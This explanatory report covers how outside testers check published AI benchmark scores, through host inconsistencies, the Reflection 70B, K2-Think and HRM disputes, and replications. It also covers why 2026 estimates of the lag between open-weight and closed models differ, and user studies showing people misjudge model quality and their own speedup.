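For *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) chose open-weight models so that others could repeat the work. Hung collected 35,880 answers from four models, all through hosting services. Some early questions to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went to one host's 8-bit version before Hung switched to another service. For Mistral's model, Hung used an address ending in "latest", so the same address will lead to a different model when Mistral releases one. Some questions for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B went to a second address on the same host, with "2507" in its name. That number stands for July 2025, when Alibaba released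 a retrained version, so the results for "Qwen3" probably mix two models, although Hung writes that both addresses serve the same weights. Hung deserves credit for disclosing these switches.

### The same weights at different hosts

Shortly after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, Artificial Analysis ran the model on the 2025 AIME 32 times at each of about a dozen hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports the median scores from that round and from a second round published on 20 August.

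| Host | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |
| Google Vertex | Not listed | 83.3% |

Chance can't explain the larger gaps between hosts. Every host faced the same 30 questions, so the only chance variation was between attempts, and over 32 attempts this gives a standard error of less than 2 points. Microsoft traced its low score to an old version of vLLM on Azure that ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. The score rose by 13 points after the company updated the software. CompactifAI discloses that it sells heavily compressed versions of open models, but its advertising also said that they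 retained the original accuracy.

A more recent comparison, *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), examined 19 services offering gpt-oss-120b. The six sold as faster or 8-bit versions scored an average of 9 points lower on AIME and 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 than the other 13. These figures need caution. The paper gives the largest AIME gap as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another, and its best host scored only 51%, so its setup must have differed a great deal from Artificial Analysis's. It also treats 16-bit services as the full-precision original, although OpenAI published most of this model's weights in 4-bit form.

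A customer can't use price to spot a poor host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charge within 5% of the official price for popular models, while their speed and the length of text they accept vary much more.

A difference between hosts isn't always a defect. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much their replies differed from a reference copy's. Replies from Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more than those from the other two. According to the study, the cause could be damaged weights or just a different prompt format. Cerebras is also the host Gao and colleagues used as their standard for gpt-oss.

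Customers blame the model when a host runs it badly, so developers have a commercial reason to check hosts. Moonshot AI began publishing checks of the companies that host its Kimi models. On 15 November 2025 it sent the same 4,000 requests to each host and counted how many of the tool calls were in the correct format. The table gives some of the results from its *K2 Vendor Verifier*.

| Where the model ran | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2 0905 |
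|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| NovitaAI | 96.5% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Chutes | 83.1% | 96.7% |

DeepInfra made no errors with one Kimi model but made errors in 13% of its calls with the other, so a host that runs one model well may not run the next one well. Moonshot AI also sells access to Kimi, so it has an interest in showing that its rivals do worse. But it published the testing program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes its result can run the check. The company also says in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that the testing company Andon Labs independently found an advantage for the official service.

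However, Moonshot AI earned its perfect score with its deployed service, which includes a component that the vLLM engineer calls an "Enforcer". The Enforcer prevents the model from choosing tokens that would call a tool the request didn't offer. Without it, the same model often calls tools that don't exist in the current conversation. So some of the hosts in the table may have been running the weights correctly and lacked only this software, which isn't included when people download Kimi's weights.

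When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in 2026, it replaced this check with the broader set that takes 15 hours. It began giving hosts early access to new models so that they could find mistakes before customers did, and promised a public leaderboard of hosts. The company explained that differences between its own service and others were widespread. Anyone who tests through a host can guard against these differences by naming one host in the request, instead of letting a routing service choose, and by reproducing a published score there first.

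### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that he said he had fine-tuned to notice and correct its own mistakes. He wrote that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested", in a post quoted in Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*. The weights were on Hugging Face within a day.

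Artificial Analysis tested the model and found that it did worse than the Llama model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong, that the public files mixed several models, and that the version on his company's servers was better. He gave a few people private access to a version there. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that Artificial Analysis got better scores from it but couldn't confirm which model it was testing. New weights then appeared on Hugging Face, but they also scored well below the private version. Meanwhile, users found signs that the company's service was sometimes passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

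Shumer apologised on 10 September. About three weeks later Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation along with the weights, training data, training scripts and test code. He had found a bug in the test code that inflated some scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives the figures before and after the correction.

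| Benchmark | Announced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.9% |

Chaudhary said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had hosted the model, objected that at least four had changed. Chaudhary's count is defensible if it allows for chance variation. The scores on MATH and GSM8K fell by more than the usual margin of error, but the drops on HumanEval and IFEval were within it. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the drop there amounts to about three problems.

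Chaudhary denied that the service had ever used Claude, although he could reproduce some of the strange replies that had made people suspect it. Critics on Reddit pointed out that he'd had a month to train a new model to give such replies. Outsiders couldn't settle this, because the accusation was about what had been running on private servers in September.

Outsiders could use the public weights to show that the downloadable model did not perform as announced, but the test code was needed to explain why two of the scores were too high.

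### K2-Think

In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter model unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. MBZUAI and G42 (2025) said in their announcement that it outperformed leading reasoning models 20 times larger. Cheng, Fan and colleagues reported in *K2-Think* that it matched or surpassed larger models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

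Researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab replied the same month with *Debunking the Claims of K2-Think*. They searched the public datasets K2-Think was trained on and found at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH problems on which the developers later tested it. They also objected to the comparison with rival models. K2-Think's published scores came from a procedure in which another model, of undisclosed size, wrote a plan for each problem and picked the best of three answers, while the rivals got one attempt and no help. Cheng and colleagues do call K2-Think a "reasoning system" in their title, but a reader of the announcement would have thought that the 32-billion-parameter model produced the scores by itself.

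The ETH researchers then ran the model themselves on recent mathematics competitions, testing every model under the same conditions. They judged it competent, but it performed well below gpt-oss-120b and no better than the much smaller gpt-oss-20b.

This check needed both the weights and the training data. With the weights alone, the researchers could have shown that the model did worse on new problems, but only guessed at why. The developers were more open than most, which made them easier to criticise. They do not appear to have answered the criticisms directly. In January 2026 they released a successor, MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), again with links to its dataset and code.

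### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Sapient, a small laboratory in Singapore, published *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, which presented a model inspired by the brain. A slow planning module works with a fast one that handles details. With only 27 million parameters, the model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

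ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, repeated the test on 100 puzzles that it keeps off the internet. It reports in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that the model scored 32%, compared with 41% on the 400 public puzzles. The run took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50. ARC Prize calls the 9-point drop "on the high side of normal variation". The margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so chance alone could explain it. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the model scored 2%.

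So the score was roughly right, but ARC Prize also asked whether the two-speed design was the reason for it. Its researchers changed one part of the program at a time and trained the model again:

- With a transformer (the standard design of language models) of the same size in place of the two modules, the score came within about 5 points of the original, without any tuning.
- Letting the model revise its answer once, instead of answering in a single pass, added 13 points. With eight passes the score was double that of a single pass.
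- When they trained only on the example grids from the 400 public test puzzles, and left out 560 other puzzles, the model still scored 31%.

ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from repeated revision and from training on examples of the puzzles in the test, while the brain-inspired part contributed little. Training on those examples wasn't cheating, because the model never saw the grids it had to solve. But it means the model can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on, which is a serious limit for something presented as a general way of reasoning.

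The developers cooperated with the check. They said they had tried showing the model the examples when it answered, as most systems do, and that this worked on larger sets of puzzles but did significantly worse on a set as small as ARC. ARC Prize did not test that explanation. Its own conclusion gained support later in the year, when a model with a single network and about 7 million parameters reached roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize.

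The code made this check possible. Finished weights alone would have been nearly useless, because the model has to train on each new set of puzzles before it can answer them, and measuring what a component contributes requires removing it and training again. ARC Prize published its modified code in turn.

### A score that held up

OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b solved 60.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the older benchmark of software repairs. There was reason to doubt this, because the larger gpt-oss-120b had scored only 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, against the 62.4% that OpenAI claimed for it. OpenAI had not disclosed the scaffold it used or most of the tools.

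Mavrin used the models' behaviour to work out which tools to supply. In the leaderboard's logs, gpt-oss-120b had tried 860 times to call a file-editing tool it had not been given, which suggested that it had been trained with that tool. Mavrin then gave gpt-oss-20b coding problems without any tools and recorded which ones it tried to call. When asked to list tools, it named more than 170, but it called only a handful while working on the problems. Mavrin supplied that handful and wrote a scaffold that used the model's own message format.

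| Test | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high effort | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2% to 64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium effort | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3% to 57.7% |
| AIME 2025 with tools, medium effort | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5% to 95.0% |

At high effort, Mavrin restarted any attempt in which the model ran out of room for text, which may have raised that score a little. The medium-effort result doesn't have this problem and is just as close. The weights alone were enough for this check, though it would have taken far less work if OpenAI had published its scaffold. Mavrin says the wrong scaffold also explains the low leaderboard score of gpt-oss-120b. That is plausible, but Mavrin tested only the smaller model.

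Successful replications get much less attention than scandals, so the famous cases are a poor guide to how often published scores are wrong. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) ran many models, including closed ones such as GPT-5.4, in a single scaffold and matched or exceeded the published score, within the margin of error, for 61 of 66 model-benchmark pairs. Outsiders can evidently reproduce many of a closed model's scores, but only while the company still offers the model, whereas they can re-test an open-weight model even after its developer withdraws it.

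## Why measurements of the gap between open and closed models disagree

DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 Pro model in April 2026. By early May, readers could find estimates that it was two months, three to six months, or eight months behind the best closed models. These are all estimates of capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a certain level and an open-weight model matching it. They differ mainly because the people who made them chose different tests, combined the scores differently and counted the months from different dates.

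When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Its evidence for the headline included K3's win over the top US models in a test of building web pages. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the best closed models at hacking. The two results are compatible because they measure different skills.

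### The estimates published in 2026

DeepSeek gave its own estimate of the gap in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, evaluated the same model and then a newer Chinese one in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI, Mozilla and Raschka made more general estimates.

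| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | April | V4 Pro with closed models, on reasoning tests | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | 1 May | V4 Pro with US models, on nine benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May | The best open and closed models each day, on an index of many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | 8 July | GLM-5.2 with US models, on nine benchmarks | about 6 months |
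| AISI | July | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with closed models, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | The length of task that models can complete | about 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, on an index of many benchmarks | 64 days when its weights came out |

CAISI inferred the two-month figure for V4 Pro from DeepSeek's results, which put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old. DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, which suggested that it "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, quotes those words as if they described V4 as a whole, but DeepSeek was writing only about reasoning.

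### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI downloaded V4 Pro and ran it on rented data-centre chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its installation, CAISI first ran GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, and got 90%, compared with the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported.

CAISI then used nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two were held-out tests, whose questions are unlikely to have been in V4's training data. One was PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting a program in another programming language. The other was a set of visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, although a few outside companies may have seen them. CAISI says it committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those V4 did well on.

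| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
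| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall | CAISI's ability scale | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but scored 199 points lower overall. The way CAISI calculates the overall figure helps explain why.

### Ability minus difficulty

CAISI borrowed its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

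*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of all the models on all the tasks. A task that most models fail gets a high difficulty, and solving it is evidence of high ability. This method lets CAISI compare models that were not all run on the same tests. CAISI fitted 35 models and 16 benchmarks together, including older ones.

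The points in the last row of the table are a rescaled version of *θ*, on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so for two models attempting the same task:

ratio of their odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, so its odds of solving a task are 10^1.15 times as high, or about 14 times. If V4 has a 50% chance of solving a task, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a chance of about 93%. Opus 4.6, 199 points above V4, would have a chance of about 76%.

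Those figures apply to tasks of equal difficulty, but most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which reduces the difference between the models' average scores. Suppose V4 has a 90% chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest, for an average of 50%. GPT-5.5 would then have chances of 99% and 61%, for an average of 80%. This is closer to what CAISI observed on PortBench, where V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

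CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for each of these two models. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference between the models is about 40 points, and GPT-5.5 would still have a 92% to 95% chance of solving a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving. Random error therefore can't explain why other estimates are so much lower than CAISI's. The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in every subject, and V4's scores fit that assumption badly.

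### The choice and weighting of tests

On three of the nine benchmarks (the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), V4 averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. On the other six, V4 was very slightly ahead. In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) trace CAISI's large gap to those three tests and question each of them. CAISI ran V4 on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest, nobody outside CAISI can see PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

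CAISI's weighting adds to the influence of the three tests that V4 did worst on. CAISI gave each subject equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject. The hacking test and ARC-AGI-2 were the only tests in their subjects, so each counted for a fifth of the total, while each mathematics test counted for a fifteenth. Those two tests and PortBench, the third that V4 did badly on, carried half of the weight across the nine tests. Simple averages of the published percentages show the effect, though they are cruder than CAISI's method.

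| How the tests count | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other six tests only | 87.2% | 87.8% | V4 leads by 0.7 |
| All nine tests equally | 76.9% | 72.1% | Opus leads by 4.8 |
| All five subjects equally | 70.7% | 63.1% | Opus leads by 7.7 |

The right weighting depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants help with school mathematics has no reason to give hacking a fifth of the total, but a government worried about cyberattacks might give it more.

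V4 may have done badly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 because their questions were secret. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that developers of open models tune them harder for the public ones. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because V4 also trailed Opus 4.6 on the public hacking test, by 14 points. The closed models also differ more from each other on these three tests. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.6 by an average of 20 points on them and by less than 5 on the other six. When every model scores above 90% on a test, as in mathematics, the test can't show a gap of even 10 points.

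DeepSeek's report tested V4 on knowledge, mathematics, programming contests, long documents and work with software tools, but not on hacking or ARC-AGI-2. V4 had the highest score on several of the tests. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combination of benchmarks. It puts V4 level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap the site has recorded, whereas CAISI put the same weights eight months behind.

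The lag can differ even within one skill. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. V4 did worse on that attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking. AISI's overall range of 4 to 7 months therefore seems to understate V4's lag on long attacks, although AISI treats those results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. On Epoch AI's separate hacking index, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Barry puts the lag in hacking at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

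Changes in the tests also make it hard to follow the gap over time. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months in May to six in July, but by then CAISI had removed ARC-AGI-2 and added a second hacking test. The lower estimate may reflect a better open model, different tests, or both. The research firm SemiAnalysis deals with this by dividing the history into eras and comparing models on the benchmarks that mattered in each.

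### A gap in score and a gap in time

Dividing a gap in score by the points closed models gain per month converts it into a gap in time, but the result depends on which months are used, because progress is uneven. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 is 261 points above Opus 4.6, which came out 77 days before it. At that pace, V4's 460-point deficit would represent about four and a half months of progress. CAISI's figure of eight months comes from looking back to GPT-5, the August 2025 model that V4 performed most like. Both calculations use the same scores, but the first gives a shorter time because closed models had recently been improving much faster than before.

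A lag measured by looking back also doesn't show when an open model will match GPT-5.5. AISI makes this point about hacking, where GPT-5.5 and another closed model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had just made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded. A jump like that immediately widens the gap in score, but the lag stays the same that day because it depends on when closed models reached the best open model's current level.

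Epoch AI measures the gap between open and closed models in both index points and months, and the two measurements seem to contradict each other. From January to May 2026, the gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's index, or four months. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but those models came out eight and a half months apart.

Much of the discrepancy comes from a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the test scores. It counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag would be six months. The lenient rule allows for uncertainty, but it also tends to make poorly measured models look closer to the frontier.

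The size of a point can also change from year to year. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at about 7 points and compared it to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but in its 2026 table those two models are 2.7 points apart. So if the reported gap is 7 points one year and 8 the next, readers can't conclude that it grew by a point.

Mozilla started from the length of tasks. The research organisation METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla found that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and that open models are about 4.4 months behind. The lag and the ratio of task lengths are connected by the formula

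lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

so 4.4 months corresponds to closed models managing tasks 1.74 times as long. Mozilla also gives open models a faster doubling time of 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. Epoch AI's lag rose slightly over the previous period, from three months to four, which is a good reason not to extend Mozilla's trend that far. Mozilla also writes that for tasks under eight hours "either model does the job", which is too strong for a measure that allows a model to fail half the time.

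### Which date the count starts from

Suppose one closed model scores 100 in January, another scores 110 in June, and an open model scores 102 in September. Comparing the open model with the closed model whose score is closest, the January one, gives a lag of eight months. Comparing it with the first closed model to score at least 102, the June one, gives a lag of three months. CAISI uses the first method when it compares V4 with GPT-5, though it also found a gap of roughly eight months between its trend lines for US and Chinese models. Raschka uses the second method.

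The end date matters as much. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days before Moonshot AI published Kimi's weights on 4 November. But customers could use Kimi on the company's servers from 23 October, as Willison (2026) reported that day in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days. By 3 December, when Raschka published the comparison, no better open model had appeared and the lag had grown to 93 days.

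The lag is thus lowest on the day of a release, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Epoch AI's average includes those waiting periods, so it will usually be higher than a release-day figure. Raschka's other release-day figures range from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

Measurements also differ in which groups of models they compare. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while Epoch AI and Raschka compare closed models with open ones. The results are similar as long as the best closed models are American and the best open ones are Chinese. American open-weight models need a separate figure. In December, Raschka put the best of them, Ergo, 177 days behind closed models.

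### Objections to CAISI's result

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and DeepSeek competes with American companies. In 2025, CAISI announced its evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks" and warned of possible risks to US national security. An agency with that outlook could choose tests that make a Chinese model look weak.

Fixing the benchmarks in advance is a reasonable protection against choosing them by their results, though readers have only CAISI's word that it did so. It would not stop CAISI from favouring subjects in which it already expected American models to lead. CAISI did publish results that favour DeepSeek. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. AISI used different tests and also found V4 at least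 five months behind in hacking. That is useful support, but Britain is a close partner of the United States, and the two institutes evaluated Kimi K3 together.

Outsiders can't check PortBench for the kind of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, because CAISI has promised to publish a detailed description of the test but not the questions. But the result doesn't depend much on PortBench. If we leave it out and weight the subjects equally, Opus 4.6's lead over V4 falls only from 7.7 points to 6.6. Other testers can repeat most of the evaluation, because V4's weights and the other seven benchmarks apart from ARC-AGI-2 are public.

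Brand and Lambert have a stronger objection to the test setup. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and a fixed token budget. Brand and Lambert argue that models perform better in the software they trained with, such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and with instructions written for them. CAISI used one setup to keep the comparison fair, but the same setup can suit one model better than another. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's report lists 80.6% for V4 and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. In CAISI's test, V4 scored about 7 points lower than that and Opus about 2 points lower. CAISI's setup may have lowered V4's score more than Opus's, or DeepSeek's own software may have inflated V4's reported score.

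CAISI does make some allowances. It tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with the developer's recommended prompt, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. AISI says it probably underestimates open models slightly because it did not adapt its setup to them. Better setups would help closed models too, and Brand and Lambert disagree about the outcome, with Brand believing that open models are closer to the frontier than Lambert does.

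### What all the measurements support

These estimates cover only released models. Raschka and Epoch AI both note that closed developers may have stronger models they haven't released, so open models could be further behind than the estimates suggest. The measurements also disagree about whether the gap is growing. AISI found that the gap in hacking was 6–10 months through most of 2025 and then narrowed to 4–7 months, while Epoch AI found that the overall gap had grown slightly.

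Open-weight models scored highest on some individual tests in 2026, but the best closed model on sale stayed ahead on every broad measure. The best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released roughly two to eight months earlier.

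## What people learn from trying a model, and how to run a fairer test

Trying a chatbot on a few questions can mislead someone who wants to check a company's published score. In several experiments, people who had used a model and seen its answers directly still misjudged how good it was or how much it had helped them.

### Whether use corrects a false description

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people in the United States use a chatbot after reading a description of it that was often false. The chatbot ran on one of six models: a weak, a middling and a strong one from each of OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The description named a model from the same family and gave its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For 54 people, this was the model they then used. Another 54 read about a stronger model than the one they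 used (GPT-5 instead of GPT-3.5, for example), and the other 54 read about a weaker one.

Everyone then did three tasks with the chatbot, spending at least five minutes on each. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They rated the model before and after these tasks. The average ratings before use were:

| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | Intelligence (1 to 7) |
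|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Researchers often express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. Between the overstated and understated groups, *d* was 0.43 for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. At 0.66, a random person from the overstated group would give a higher rating than a random person from the understated group about 68% of the time.

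After the tasks, people who had read an overstated description lowered their ratings and people who had read an understated one raised them. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. They give no size or significance test for the remaining gap, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the initial one. But the overstated group had weaker models on average, which makes any lead it kept in the ratings more striking. The paper is also inconsistent, because its account of the procedure puts the first ratings before people read the descriptions. If that order is right, the descriptions can't have caused the initial gap, although a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = .0009 for intelligence).

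The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used. GPT-5 marked the work against fixed criteria, and each step up in the actual model raised the marks by 0.44 standard deviations (*p* = .0006). Each step up in how the model was described raised them by 0.14, which chance could explain (*p* = .28). The margin of error on the 0.14 figure is about 0.25, so a flattering description may still help a little.

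People's opinions changed for other reasons. The next table shows how strongly three things correlated with a change in ratings.

| Possible reason for a change of opinion | Usefulness and ease of use | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Growth in the person's confidence at the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Only the figures for quality could be due to chance. The link with expectations is partly true by definition, since someone who says a model fell short will naturally rate it lower than before. Morabito and colleagues answer that they asked the two questions at different times and on different scales. The quality scores were noisy. They correlated at only 0.30 with human raters' scores, and the raters agreed with each other no better. Noise weakens a measure's correlation with everything else, so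 people may have noticed quality more than the table suggests.

The experiment lasted one session, and its participants came from a paid survey website. Weeks of use might correct a false impression more fully. Still, people should rate a model without knowing which one it is. Chatbot Arena already works this way, though its voters may recognise a model by its style.

### When a capable model doesn't help its users

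Morabito's participants got better work from better models, but in a larger trial, people got no benefit from models that did well when tested alone. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran the trial with colleagues at Oxford in 2024 and reported it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They asked 1,298 British adults what they would do in everyday medical situations, such as having a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered.

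Three doctors wrote ten new scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Bean's team randomly assigned each participant to one of three models or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants with a model did not know which one they had. The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models.

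| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

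People who used the models chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

The second and third rows show two separate losses. First, users often left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those the user never gave the rest. Second, users had trouble picking out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

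Tests without real users did not predict this. For some conditions, models scored above 80% on exam questions, but fewer than 20% of the people using them gave a correct answer. When GPT-4o played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the users, because a real patient has no doctor's summary to paste into a chatbot. The models are also two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether the people using them would also do better. The trial is therefore weak evidence about today's chatbots, but much stronger evidence that a claim about a model's medical knowledge does not show how well patients will do with it.

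### Feeling faster

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference a model makes to people's results. Users can easily misjudge their own uplift. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

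The programmers had timed their own tasks, but they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they had to guess how long it would have taken the other way. A person who tries a chatbot at work has the same problem.

The 19% slowdown is out of date, though people still quote it as if it described AI in general. It came from a trial of tools available between February and June 2025, and its 95% interval ran from 2% to 39%. METR (2026), which ran that trial, began another in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI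 to shorten substantially.

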